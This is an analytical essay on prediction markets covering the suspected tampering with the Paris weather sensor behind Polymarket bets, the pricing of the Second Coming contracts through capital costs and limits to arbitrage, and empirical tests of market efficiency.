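The temperature averaged about 18 °C on the afternoon of 6 April, but at around 7 p.m. the reading suddenly rose to 22 °C and then fell back, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. They report that one user won $14,000 by betting on 22 °C. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* gives the winning temperature as 21 °C and names the account as "Hoaqin". The account was less than a month old and had staked $735, implying a price of about 5 cents a share. It won another $2,200 by betting that the day's high would not be 18 °C.

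The second jump came on 15 April. The temperature reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and began to fall, then rose from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes while the humidity dropped abruptly, as Insurance Journal reports from the station's data. A trader called "xX25Xx" had staked $119 and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Those figures imply a price of about half a cent a share for the bet that 18 °C would not be the day's maximum. With the temperature falling, most traders had evidently decided that 18 °C would be the maximum.

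Press reports often put the total winnings at about $34,000, the sum of the $14,000 and $20,000 that Kennedy and colleagues give for the two days. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* attributes the whole sum to one unknown user, but the other reports name different accounts for the two days. DL News found that another account, "Jiuzhou", had turned $500 into more than $3,000 by betting on 22 °C on 15 April. Bets on the two days' contracts totalled about $1.4 million, and each day's volume was more than double the usual.

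Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, noticed both jumps and told Météo-France. So did Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company checks the airport's weather data for insurance contracts. Météo-France's technicians examined the data and inspected the station. The agency then filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. In a statement to DL News, it cited "physical findings" on one of the instruments as well as the sensor data. On 19 April Polymarket began settling the Paris contracts using readings from another airport, Le Bourget.

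The police opened an investigation but declined to discuss it with reporters. The April coverage mentions no arrest or named suspect. On 14 May The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still wrote that the tampering had "allegedly" happened.

The two jumps and the winning bets are established, and the readings were almost certainly false. An analysis by the firm Bubblemaps, cited by NPR, found that no other weather station in the area recorded the second jump, and Hallali says the weather does not behave this way by itself. A faulty sensor could produce one false reading, but deliberate interference is much more likely given two evening jumps within nine days, the physical findings and the heavy betting.

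How somebody might have tampered with the sensor is guesswork. The battery-powered hairdryer in many headlines comes from speculation on internet forums, where others suggested a lighter. Both are plausible, since Hallali says a portable heat source could raise the reading by several degrees within minutes, and Engadget reports that the sensor stood on a public road. But Schneier goes too far in stating as fact that gamblers take hairdryers to weather sensors.

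The link between the winners and the sensor is also unproven. Somebody watching the live readings could have bought shares as the temperature rose, before other traders noticed. But xX25Xx's behavior is suspicious. The user paid a very low price, bet 20 times their usual amount, and deleted the account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. None of this shows who tampered with the sensor, or whether the same person was responsible on both evenings.

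### Why a thermometer is a tempting target

Awad's paper, dated a month before the Paris jumps, includes physical measurements in its list of causally inert events. The air temperature over Paris belongs on that list, but a thermometer reading does not if people can reach the thermometer. Half a cent was probably a reasonable price for a bet that the evening air would warm by several degrees, but it was far too low for a bet that the station would report such a rise. A search for time travellers would therefore have to rule out instrument tampering as well as dishonest officials.

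A rough calculation shows why someone would take the risk. A person who buys *n* shares at an average price of *p* dollars and succeeds with probability *s* gains *n*(*s* − *p*) dollars on average, before other costs. Judging by its stake and profit, the xX25Xx account held about 21,500 shares. With a 90% chance of success, its expected gain would have been about $19,000. Heating a sensor costs almost nothing, so the main deterrent is the risk of punishment.

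Tampering is also most profitable when the market price implies that the event is very unlikely. At about half a cent a share, $119 buys about 21,500 shares, if that many are for sale, compared with 238 at 50 cents. A very low price on a contract that depends on one exposed instrument therefore partly reflects how unlikely traders think tampering is.

Moving the Paris contracts to Le Bourget left them dependent on a single station. Using the median of five stations would be safer, because someone would have to heat at least three of them to control the result. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that Kalshi has arranged to settle some of its weather contracts with data from The Weather Company. This will prevent tampering only if the company's figures do not depend on a single sensor that a trader can reach. Trading in Kalshi's climate and weather category is on pace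 to reach $1.1 billion a year, which increases the potential reward for tampering.

### From eclipses to speeches

Inertness is partly a matter of degree and depends on how many people could change the result, what it would cost them and how much they could win. Awad recognises this for sport, counting only markets "too small to influence play" as inert. The table lists contracts roughly from least to most sensitive.

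| Subject of the contract | Ways to influence the event | Ways to influence the resolution source |
|---|---|---|
| Eclipse | None | Dispute the wording of the contract |
| Large earthquake | Almost none | Exploit a revised magnitude near the contract's threshold |
| Temperature at a station | Almost none within a day | Heat or cool the sensor |
| Sports result | Bribe a player or referee | Press officials to change a ruling |
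| Election | Use the price to sway donors, the press and voters | Interfere with the count or its certification |
| A speaker's words | Persuade the speaker, or be the speaker | Dispute what counts as saying the word |

Eclipses are the safest from interference but useless for Awad's test, because astronomers can calculate them centuries ahead. Large earthquakes are much better, since nobody can predict their dates or cause one on demand. Drilling and wastewater injection set off some earthquakes, mostly small ones, so a contract on a minor tremor near an oilfield would be more vulnerable to interference.

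Wildfires do not belong near the top of the table, because a single person with a match can start one, although Awad lists all natural disasters as inert. *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets* (Paddison, 2026) describes contracts on wildfires. *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique* (Boursorama, 2026) reports accusations that Polymarket, which is contesting a ban in France, tempts people to start fires to win bets. These accusations do not establish that any trader has lit a fire.

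In sport, a few people can control the result, and a single player can control some minor outcomes, such as whether they commit a foul. Leagues therefore rely on close scrutiny and heavy penalties. One trader would find it harder to decide an election, but far more people see the price and can react to it. It is uncertain which way the price would move votes, because Simon's bandwagon and underdog effects work against each other.

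A speaker can easily decide the outcome of a contract on their own words. NPR mentions contracts that let traders bet on which words President Trump will say. In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, told listeners at the end of an earnings call that he had been following a prediction market on what the company would say. He then read out several of the words traders had bet on.

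## Why a contract on a near-impossible event trades above zero

Polymarket's contracts on the return of Jesus Christ concern an event that no trader can bring about and nobody is likely to learn of early. In *Betting on Jesus Can Save You From Insiders*, Davies (2026) points out that traders could be fairly sure nobody had inside information. Most traders also put the chance at zero or very close to it, yet a Yes share has usually cost between 1 and 4 cents. Evidently, a price can stay a few cents above $0 even when most traders are almost certain the event won't happen.

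### Two years of prices

The 2025 contract drew more than $100,000 in bets in its first three days. The price of Yes touched 5 cents and then settled at about 3, with about nine months left. Firstpost reported this as a 3% chance of the Second Coming. According to BitPinas' *Will Jesus Christ Return in 2025?*, the price later peaked at around 3.3 cents in May and had fallen to 2 by mid-July.

Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports that traders put $3.3 million into the contract over the year, most of it on No. Only some No buyers earned the 5.5% in the headline. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* applies the figure to people who bought in April, and Parry's *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?* (2026) applies it to those who bought at the spring peak. A trader who paid 96.7 cents for No in mid-May gained 3.4% in seven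 and a half months, or about 5.5% a year. One who paid 98 cents in mid-July gained 2% in five and a half months, or about 4.5% a year.

The 2026 contract opened at 2.6 cents in December 2025, according to thetimes.gr's *Bets on Jesus Christ's Return Surge to Nearly $1 Million Overnight* (2026). Reports of its January price range from just under 2 cents to about 3. CoinDesk implies the lower figure for early in the month, and the economist Sethi, in *Imperfect Information*, puts the price at about 2 cents before it rose. Edelstein (2026) gives 2.5 cents in *When Derivatives Distort The Odds On Polymarket, Fake News Follows*, and Gizmodo gives about 3. The price then climbed to 4.7 cents on 10 February and was still at 4 cents on 19 February. By 12 June it had fallen to 2.1 cents, according to CryptoSlate's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?*.

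Meanwhile, trading volume grew from about $900,000 in early February to $22 million two weeks later, $45 million by mid-March (Fortune, 2026) and more than $70 million by December. These totals count a share again each time it changes hands. On 12 June the volume was $63.7 million, but the open interest, which is the collateral behind all outstanding shares, was only $1.83 million. At 2.1 cents each, the Yes shares were worth about $38,000 altogether, while holders of No shares had almost $1.8 million tied up.

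### What it costs to bet against

Shortly after the 2025 contract opened, traders were offering to buy enough Yes shares that someone betting No against all of them could have made about $13,000. But doing so would have locked up more than $1 million until the end of the year for a return of little more than 1%, when US Treasury bills paid about 4% a year.

The same comparison gives the price at which No buyers should stop. If Yes costs *p* dollars, a No share costs 1 − *p* and pays $1 after *T* years, so a trader who is certain of No gains *p*. Elsewhere, at an annual return *r*, the same money would earn (1 − *p*)*rT*. Betting No is better only if

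*p* > (1 − *p*)*rT*, which means *p* > *rT* / (1 + *rT*).

With interest at 4% a year and nine months to wait, *rT* is 0.03 and the stopping price is 0.03/1.03, or 2.9 cents. This price is the discount that compensates No buyers for waiting, so it reflects interest rather than a 2.9% chance of the event.

If the event has a nonzero probability *q*, a risk-neutral No buyer instead stops buying when the Yes price falls to (*q* + *rT*)/(1 + *rT*). A 1% chance would raise that price from 2.9 cents to 3.9 cents.

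| Date | Price of Yes | Stopping price at 4% a year, if the event is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Soon after opening, 2025 | 3 cents | 2.9 cents |
| May 2025 | 3.3 cents | about 2.5 cents |
| Mid-July 2025 | 2 cents | 1.8 cents |
| Early January 2026 | just under 2 cents | 3.8 cents |
| 10 February 2026 | 4.7 cents | 3.4 cents |
| 19 February 2026 | 4 cents | 3.3 cents |
| 12 June 2026 | 2.1 cents | 2.2 cents |

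The market price was close to the stopping price soon after the 2025 contract opened, in July 2025 and in June 2026. In January 2026 it was well below the stopping price, so buyers of No were accepting about 2% for a year's wait when Treasury bills paid twice that. The formula gives the price at which traders who require a return of *r* stop buying No. Some traders will accept a lower return, perhaps because their money is already on the exchange and would otherwise earn nothing there, so the price can fall below that point.

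The locked-up capital explanation also implies that the price should fall toward zero as the deadline approaches. Gizmodo reported that the 2025 contract was trading around 3 cents at the end of the year. If that is right, something else was keeping the price up, because with a month left, tying up the money costs only a third of a cent.

### A bet on another bet's price

The rise in February 2026 had a different cause. Polymarket opened a spin-off contract on whether the main contract's price would be above 5 cents during the hour after midnight on 17 February. Traders could influence the spin-off's outcome by buying the main contract, which would raise its price.

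Gizmodo put the price of a Yes share in the spin-off at about 25 cents. Suppose a trader bought 20,000 of them for $5,000. If pushing the main contract above 5 cents took 200,000 Yes shares at an average of 4.5 cents, that would cost another $9,000. The spin-off would then pay $20,000, leaving a profit of $6,000 even if the trader recovered nothing from the main contract. Traders who had bet against the spin-off had an incentive to sell Yes in the main contract to keep its price down.

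The attempt failed. The main price never reached 5 cents, and the spin-off settled at zero after more than $665,000 of trading. Edelstein reports that Polymarket nevertheless used X to publicise the higher odds. He also quotes Sethi, who wrote that the price movements had nothing to do with aggregating information, because most traders knew there was no chance of a Second Coming that year and were trying to outwit one another.

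The spin-off doesn't explain everything about that month. Two days after it expired, the main contract still cost 4 cents, although nobody had a reason to hold the price up for the spin-off's sake anymore. Traders were then slow to bring the price down, even though a No share at 96 cents offered a return of nearly 5% a year.

The same thing can happen in contracts that people take more seriously. In September 2024 Polymarket listed a contract on whether Kamala Harris or Donald Trump would have the higher price in its presidential market for most of a three-hour period one Friday. Harris was trading at about 47 cents and Trump at 51. Sethi described a group of traders who bet heavily on Harris to put her ahead for those hours, one of whom bet about $2.5 million. Anyone who took the resulting prices as news about the election would have been misled.

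### Who buys Yes

Locked-up capital explains why buyers of No stop pushing the Yes price down at 2 or 3 cents, but not why anyone buys Yes shares, which almost everybody considers worthless. Every No share needs a Yes buyer on the other side. On 22 November 2026, Blaze Media's *No one knows the day or hour of Jesus' return* reported that one trader had already lost $58,000 betting on Yes.

One answer, which Parry repeats, is that Yes buyers don't expect Jesus to return but do expect No holders to need their cash back. Suppose a trader bought No at 97 cents in the spring. In the autumn the trader finds an election contract at 70 cents that they think is worth 85, but has no spare money on the exchange. The trader therefore sells the No share at 95 cents, accepting a 2-cent loss to free the cash. A No price of 95 cents corresponds to a Yes price of 5 cents, so someone who bought Yes at 3 cents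 makes 2 cents, a gain of two thirds.

A week before the 2024 US presidential election, Polymarket traders priced Harris at about 0.3 cents in safe Republican states such as Kentucky, and Trump at about the same in safe Democratic states such as Massachusetts. By election day these prices had risen to around 1.5 cents, though neither candidate had become more likely to win the other's safe states. The prices rose because traders who wanted cash for other election bets were selling shares that were almost certain to pay $1. Anyone who had bought the unlikely side at 0.3 cents could sell it for five times as much.

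A similar discount appeared months earlier, in June 2024, when a contract on the Democrats winning Kentucky traded at 6.5 cents although their real chance was probably about 1%. Traders could have earned a fairly safe return of roughly 16% a year by betting against the Democrats, but they passed it up, presumably because they hoped to earn more elsewhere on the exchange. The *r* in the formula is therefore the return on the trader's next-best use of money already on Polymarket, which can be far above the Treasury bill rate.

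The cash explanation for the Second Coming contracts is plausible but incomplete. The stopping price falls every day, which puts the Yes buyer at a disadvantage. Someone who pays 2.9 cents with nine months left can resell at that price with three months left only if No holders by then require a return of 12% a year. The price fell from 3 cents to 2 in the first half of 2025, so early buyers who held on were losing money. The 2026 contract did double in a few weeks, but mostly because of the spin-off.

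Liquidity rewards probably account for some of the buying. Polymarket pays traders who keep offers standing in its order books, and when a price is below 10 cents or above 90, they must offer both to buy and to sell to qualify. So a trader who is sure that Yes is worthless may still bid for it. On a bid for 10,000 shares at 2 cents, the trader can lose at most $200, which the daily payments may cover. A well-known forecaster who claims to know the largest Yes holders in the 2025 contract attributes their buying to both the rewards and the expected demand for cash. This account is second-hand, but it's the most direct evidence available about their motives.

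Traders might also buy Yes in case the contract settles wrongly. Firstpost reports that a "consensus of credible sources" was to decide the 2025 contract. UMA holders would have voted on any dispute. In 2025 a $7 million Polymarket contract on a minerals deal between the United States and Ukraine paid out on Yes even though there had been no deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a more common problem, in which traders predict an event correctly but lose on a technicality in the rules.

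Still, a false announcement of the Second Coming would be unusually embarrassing for Polymarket, which could overrule the vote. Traders seem not to have worried much about a wrong result. If No buyers had wanted a 4% annual return and feared a 1% chance of a wrong result, they would have stopped buying in June 2026 when the Yes price fell to 3.1 cents. They kept buying until it reached 2.1 cents.

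Sincere belief is harder to assess. Bloomberg and Davies both mention believers among the bettors. Blaze Media cites Matthew 24:36, in which Jesus tells his disciples that nobody knows the day or hour, as a reason for Christians not to bet on a date. But someone who can't name the date can still give each year a small chance. Someone who expected the Second Coming within the next thousand years, with every year equally likely, would give 2026 a 0.1% chance, far too low to justify paying 2 cents. A believer who pays that much must think 2026 is more likely, and must also suppose that dollars will still be useful afterwards, which Davies doubts.

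People stake money on beliefs that others find absurd. After Trump lost the 2020 election, a contract on his winning traded at about 16 cents on the older exchange PredictIt, far more than the cost of tying up money for a couple of months could explain. So we cannot rule out belief as an explanation for a price just because the belief seems unreasonable.

Some purchases are surely jokes, and BitPinas quotes buyers joking about their bets. People have spent hundreds of dollars on Yes, which is a lot for a joke, but the total in June 2026 was small enough that fewer than 400 people holding $100 each would have accounted for every Yes share.

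Nobody can tell from the price how much each of these motives contributes, because any of them can produce a price of 2 or 3 cents. Most of them involve no belief that the event might happen.

### Why arbitrage leaves the gap open

Betting against the Second Coming is close to an arbitrage, and the mispricing persists because of limits to arbitrage. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny gave the standard account in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). In their model, specialists trade with other people's money. When a wrong price moves further from the correct value, the specialists show a loss and their investors withdraw funds. The specialists then have to sell just when the opportunity is best. Because they foresee this, they trade less aggressively from the start.

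A fund that bought No at 98 cents in January 2026 would have faced a mild form of this problem. By 10 February its shares were worth 95.3 cents, a loss of 2.8% on a bet it was practically certain to win. Polymarket makes traders pay for their shares in full, so nobody would have forced the fund to sell. But if the fund had borrowed nine tenths of the money elsewhere, it would have lost 28% of its own capital on paper, and its lender might have forced it to sell.

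Even if waiting cost nothing, the price would not determine traders' average belief. If traders stake their whole budgets, as Manski assumed in his analysis of prices and beliefs, a price of 3 cents is compatible with any average belief from 0.09% to 5.9%, about a 65-fold range. The lower figure applies if the Yes buyers put the chance just above 3% and everyone else thinks it is zero.

In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, that ambiguity disappears because the traders are cautious and their average belief equals the price. But very different beliefs can produce the same average. The price is 3 cents if every trader puts the chance at 3%, and also if traders with 3% of the money are certain of the event while the rest consider it impossible. Readers told that "the market gives it a 3% chance" may therefore assume that traders share an estimate that perhaps none of them holds.

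When two exchanges list the same ordinary event, their prices differ by a similar amount. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, collected 102,275 events from ten exchanges between 2018 and August 2025. They used a language model to find contracts that had the same meaning or whose outcomes implied one another in at least one direction, and people checked samples of the matches. About 6% of the events had such a counterpart on another exchange.

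A trader can profit from such a pair by buying Yes on one exchange and No on the other whenever the two together cost less than $1. Gebele and Matthes compared prices on seven of the exchanges, after allowing for fees and typical spreads. Even among the most heavily traded combinations, prices were usually 2–4% away from the level at which this profit disappears. Many pairs of equivalent contracts offered a profit almost the whole time both were open.

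A trader cannot merge shares from different exchanges into a dollar, and so must hold both until they pay out. Gebele and Matthes attribute the price gaps between exchanges to this obstacle rather than to disagreement about the events. It probably matters, but at ordinary interest rates the cost of waiting is too small to fully explain the gaps for many contracts. The matched events typically stayed open for several weeks. Over six weeks, a 4% annual return comes to less than half a cent on the dollar, while a trader who left a 3-cent profit untouched was passing up about 27% a year.

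Some traders presumably had better uses for their money, as in the 2024 election. Others may not have had an account on both exchanges, or may have been legally unable to open one, a restriction that is not included in the arbitrage calculation. The two contracts may also settle differently. Kalshi has settled contracts on New York's highest temperature using a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket used one at LaGuardia Airport, so a trader who bought Yes on one and No on the other could lose both bets.

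### How large a difference has to be

For a contract on a claim that most traders reject, the price of Yes has to exceed a threshold before it suggests any real chance at all. The threshold is roughly

*rT*/(1 + *rT*) + fee per share + chance of a wrong result.

If the exchange pays interest on the money behind a position, *r* falls by the interest rate. The table gives the threshold in cents, without accounting for the chance of a wrong result.

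| Time until the contract pays | 4% available elsewhere | 4% elsewhere, 3% interest from the exchange | 4% elsewhere, 1-cent fee | 10% available elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 months | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 9 months | 2.9 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| 12 months | 3.8 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 9.1 |

An exchange that invested every stake in Treasury bills and paid the interest to traders would remove most of the problem for traders who would otherwise buy Treasury bills. It would do less for traders who hoped to earn 10% on other contracts.

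Over *T* years, interest compounds and the threshold becomes 1 − 1/(1 + *r*)^*T*. For example, a contract opened in December 2026 might be on whether somebody will demonstrate a time machine by the end of 2040. At an interest rate of 4% a year, traders buying No would have no reason to push the price of Yes below 42 cents, even if they all thought a time machine impossible.

Fees can matter more than time. Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* noted that PredictIt still showed a 7% chance of a Harris win after she had lost the 2024 election. PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals. A newcomer who bought No, won and withdrew the money would have made a profit only if Yes cost more than about 5.5 cents. Fees can therefore explain most of the 7%, before counting any tendency of bettors to overpay for long shots.

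The threshold applies to ordinary prices too. If an event has a 50% chance and the contract pays in a year, a trader who can earn 4% elsewhere will pay no more than 48.1 cents for either side. The price of Yes can then be anywhere from 48.1 to 51.9 cents, and that trader will have no reason to trade. Resale narrows this range. If news next week is likely to correct the price, the trader can resell then, so *T* is a week and the range is very small. Traders in the Second Coming contracts had no such news to wait for.

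These thresholds determine how much we can learn from a price about a near-impossible claim. Suppose one person thinks an event has a 1% chance of happening within nine months and another thinks it has one chance in a million. With 4% available elsewhere, the first should expect No buyers to stop at 3.9 cents and the second at 2.9 cents. During 2026, the Second Coming contract moved by more than that one-cent difference in both directions without any relevant news. A price of 3 cents therefore gives almost no help in choosing between the two estimates, although they differ by a factor of 10,000.

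A low price is better evidence against a high probability. If the event had a 20% chance, a Yes share at 3 cents would return more than six times its cost on average, and anyone who knew this would have a strong reason to buy. This reasoning fails for contracts on human extinction, because the winnings would be worthless to the buyer.

The threshold also limits what these contracts add to the search for time travellers. A time traveller with no waiting cost would push the price of Yes closer to zero than ordinary traders do. But the difference would be only 2 or 3 cents, and the total profit in June 2026 would have been around $38,000 even if the traveller could have won every Yes holder's stake. Prices of 40 or 60 cents on uncertain events are much stronger evidence of an unclaimed profit.

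Since *r* varies with what else is happening on an exchange, the best way to measure the threshold is with another contract. Parry suggests replacing the Second Coming contract with one that simply settles on 1 January 2027. If everyone knew it would pay No, its price would measure little besides the cost of waiting. Until then, the Second Coming contract can serve as a rough substitute. Polymarket also has a contract with almost the same deadline on whether the United States will confirm before 2027 that aliens exist. If the aliens contract trades at 5 cents and the Second Coming contract at 2, the 3-cent difference is a better starting point than the 5 cents for estimating the chance of confirmation, provided that the difference lasts for weeks and no spin-off contract gives traders a reason to move either price.

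## What efficiency tests on prediction markets can show

Besides the unusual Second Coming contracts, exchanges have settled hundreds of thousands of more ordinary ones, which researchers use to test whether prices are efficient. The results bear on Awad's argument because a price of 60 cents is better evidence that nobody knew the outcome if prediction-market prices reliably reflect what people know. Researchers mainly compare prices with outcomes, look for patterns in price changes, check related contracts against one another, measure how quickly prices react to news, and test trading rules.

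### Comparing prices with outcomes

To test calibration, researchers group contracts by price and count how many in each group paid out. Bürgi and colleagues did this with their 313,972 Kalshi prices, which cover 12,403 events. Contracts with higher prices generally won more often, and the average error shrank as closing approached. But cheap contracts won too seldom and expensive ones slightly too often, a pattern known as favourite–longshot bias. The line that best fits the profit on Yes shares, before fees, is

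average profit in cents = −1.736 + 0.034 × price in cents.

If prices were unbiased, both numbers would be zero. At a price of 5 cents, the line gives a loss of about 1.6 cents, so these contracts won about 3.4% of the time. The loss falls to zero at 51 cents, and at 95 cents the line gives a gain of about 1.5 cents. Bürgi and colleagues rejected the hypothesis of unbiased prices in every year, every subject category and every band of trading volume. The slope was smaller in 2025 than in 2024, so the bias may be fading.

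A loss of only 1.6 cents is about a third of the price of a 5-cent contract. Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, after fees. The average return on all contracts was about −20% before fees because the average gives a 2-cent purchase the same weight as a 98-cent one. The return on all the money staked must be zero before fees, since one trader's loss is another's gain.

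jonbecker's *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, which analyzed 72.1 million Kalshi trades, found a milder bias in the same direction, with 5-cent contracts winning 4.18% of the time. Locked-up capital explains almost none of the bias that Bürgi and colleagues found, since they used prices from the last ten days of trading. At 4% a year, ten days' interest on a dollar is about a tenth of a cent.

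Perfect calibration would not show how much information the prices contain. Suppose there is a contract for each of 100 towns on whether the temperature there will pass 35 °C in July, and that it will in 30 of them. The table shows three possible markets. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the price and the payout in dollars, so a lower score is better.

| What the prices reflect | Prices | Contracts that pay | Brier score |
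|---|---|---|---|
| Historical frequency only | 100 at 30 cents | 30 | 0.21 |
| A good weather forecast | 40 at 60 cents, 60 at 10 cents | 24 and 6 | 0.15 |
| The outcomes themselves | 30 at $1, 70 at $0 | 30 and 0 | 0 |

All three markets are perfectly calibrated, as is any market where each price equals the probability of the event given some information set Φ. In such a market, contracts priced at 60 cents pay out 60% of the time, however much or little Φ includes.

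The Brier score does separate the three markets, but it also depends on how hard the questions are. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* (2026), which covers 7,661 markets, gives a score of 0.025 one day before the end. It compares this with 0.15 to 0.20 for the Good Judgment Project's best forecasters, but warns that they faced harder questions. That difference matters because a market whose contracts were all correctly priced at 3 or 97 cents would score 0.029 without much skill from its traders.

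Differences in question difficulty also complicate the best-known figures on the 2024 US election. Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, studied more than 2,500 political markets during the last five weeks of the campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of markets on PredictIt predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* reported this as a ranking of the exchanges, with Polymarket the least accurate. But if every favourite on an exchange is correctly priced at 67 cents, favourites should win only 67% of the time. A fair ranking would compare the exchanges on the same questions, or at least on equally hard ones.

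### Patterns in price changes

Weak-form efficiency implies that nobody can predict a contract's next price change from its past prices, so researchers test for it by looking for patterns in past prices that predict later changes.

Clinton and Huang report that daily price changes were weakly correlated or negatively autocorrelated (prices tended to fall the day after a rise). They suggest that traders were often reacting to the market itself as well as to political news.

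Recorded prices can also reverse without any mistake by traders. Suppose the highest bid stays at 48 cents all week and the lowest offer at 52. If the last trade of the day is sometimes a sale at 48 and sometimes a purchase at 52, the closing price bounces between the two. Nobody can profit from the bounce, because buying at 52 and selling at 48 loses 4 cents. Researchers can reduce this problem by using the midpoint between the bid and the offer.

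Unpredictable changes also imply a rule about how much a price should move in total. If a contract opens at *p*₀ and ends at $0 or $1, then on average

sum of squared price changes = *p*₀(1 − *p*₀).

If price changes are unpredictable, they are uncorrelated with one another, so the squared changes over a contract's life should add up, on average, to the variance of its payout. For a contract that pays $1 and opens at 50 cents, that variance is 0.25. A larger average suggests that traders overreact to news or that the recorded prices contain noise, such as trades alternating between a bid of 48 cents and an ask of 52. But the average is 0.25 whether news arrives over six months or a trader moves the price to the correct end of the range, 0 or 100 cents, a minute after opening. The test therefore cannot show how early anyone learned the outcome.

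A market with Kyle's insider in it would pass too, because other people see only a random walk.

### Consistency between related contracts

Researchers test consistency by adding up prices that must sum to a known amount, such as the Yes prices of all the candidates in an election. Saguillo and colleagues found at least one inconsistency in 662 of the 1,578 Polymarket markets with several outcomes, and in 7,051 of 17,218 individual contracts. They estimated arbitrage profit at roughly $40 million, of which about $29 million came from sets of mutually exclusive outcomes. Only about $95,000 came from trades between separate but logically linked markets, all on the US election.

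Gebele and colleagues measured arbitrage in the mutually exclusive sets again for the same twelve months and found $291,424, about a hundredth of Saguillo and colleagues' figure. The difference comes mainly from what each study counts as arbitrage. Saguillo and colleagues grouped each user's purchases over about an hour and accepted sets that were missing long shots. Gebele and colleagues required either a conversion on the exchange using shares acquired within about ten seconds, or a complete set of shares bought within ten minutes. The smaller figure is probably too low, since it excludes traders who assembled a set more slowly. The larger one must include many ordinary bets.

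Price inconsistencies can also appear in the data without existing on the exchange. Saguillo and colleagues looked for arbitrage opportunities by comparing recent trade prices, and carried each price forward for up to two and a half hours if nobody traded. Suppose No last traded at 30 cents at noon, and by one o'clock bad news has cut Yes from 70 cents to 40. The recorded prices add up to 70 cents instead of a dollar, but by then nobody will sell No for 30. Gebele and colleagues rebuilt the order books for a week in May 2026 from 308 million messages, and found that the Yes and No sides mirrored each other with 20 isolated exceptions.

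Real gaps exist in markets with several outcomes. Gebele and colleagues timed 624 of these gaps in April and May 2026. More than half lasted at least 50 minutes, and the rest typically lasted under 20 seconds.

Even if every gap vanished, the prices could still be badly wrong, because this kind of arbitrage fixes only their sum.

### Reactions to news and other public information

Researchers can test semi-strong efficiency by noting when a piece of news comes out and measuring how long the price takes to settle at a new level. If the price keeps drifting in the same direction for hours, traders were slow to use the news. Asterisk (2026) gives a case where speed was useful. When the war with Iran escalated in March 2026, the Polymarket odds of US inflation reaching 2.8% rose above 90%, while professional economists might have taken months to update their forecasts.

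When several exchanges list the same event, researchers can also test which one's prices move first. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) compared nine betting platforms during the 2024 US election and attributed nearly 85% of price discovery to Polymarket and Betfair. Polymarket led over five-minute intervals and Betfair over hourly ones. These results show where new information first affected prices, but even the fastest platform could have lagged the news.

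Another approach is to look for public information that would have improved on the price. According to Fortune (2026), an academic paper found that Kalshi's errors on inflation and unemployment were "almost the same" as those of Bloomberg's consensus of economists. Kalshi's own study reports 40.1% lower average errors on inflation. Traders can read the consensus before they bet, so prices in a semi-strong efficient market should be at least as accurate as the consensus.

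Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* reports that its forecasters beat Polymarket on central-bank decisions. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but if the result is right, public information or better analysis could have improved those prices. Jerfy's *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) tests whether the prices of related contracts help to predict an outcome once a contract's own price is known. Adding summaries of the pattern of prices across cryptocurrency and related markets improved some of the forecasting models.

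All these tests use information that eventually becomes public. If a general keeps a plan secret and then cancels it, researchers have no announcement date and cannot show that the price did not reflect the plan.

### Trading rules

If a simple trading rule based on public information makes money after costs, prices don't fully reflect that information. The favourite–longshot bias suggests one such rule, which is to buy contracts on likely outcomes. Bürgi and colleagues found that makers (traders who post offers) on Kalshi earned an average of 2.6%, often within days, on contracts they bought at 50 cents or more. Across all prices, makers lost an average of 9.6% and takers (traders who accept those offers) lost 31.5%, again with each purchase weighted equally.

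The returns on those expensive contracts had a standard deviation of 33%, so a trader would need about 640 independent bets before an average gain of 2.6% was two standard errors above zero. Traders can also buy very little at the best prices. Six days before the release of the April 2025 inflation figure, one Kalshi contract had $33.60 worth of Yes shares at the best price. A fund that traded large sums on the rule would have worsened its own prices.

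Researchers must also allow for the rules they tried and discarded. Someone who tests 100 useless rules at the 5% level should expect about five to pass by luck. The same problem affects studies of successful traders. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) examined 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits, mostly by posting offers and waiting for others to accept. Their monthly results were modestly persistent, but Akey and colleagues warn that this may reflect which accounts stay in the sample rather than skill.

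Gómez-Cram and colleagues are more confident, calling the small share of accounts that moves Polymarket prices toward the outcome "skilled winners", as Digital Today reports. If a small group does supply most of the information, how informative a particular price is depends on whether any of them traded that contract. An average over the study's 210,322 markets cannot show whether they traded in any particular one.

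Even if a test finds no profitable trading rule, insiders could still make large profits from private information, because the rules use only public data.

### The joint-hypothesis problem

A researcher can't call a price wrong without knowing what the right price would have been. Every test of efficiency therefore also tests a model of the correct price, which is known as the joint-hypothesis problem. When prices fail the test, either traders ignored information or the model is wrong.

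This problem is smaller for prediction markets than for stock markets, because a contract has a definite payout and date. Researchers can model a contract's price as the probability of the event, whereas a model of share prices needs assumptions about decades of future profits and the return investors require for taking risk. But fees, risk, the delay before payout and the pleasure of gambling can all make the price differ from the probability.

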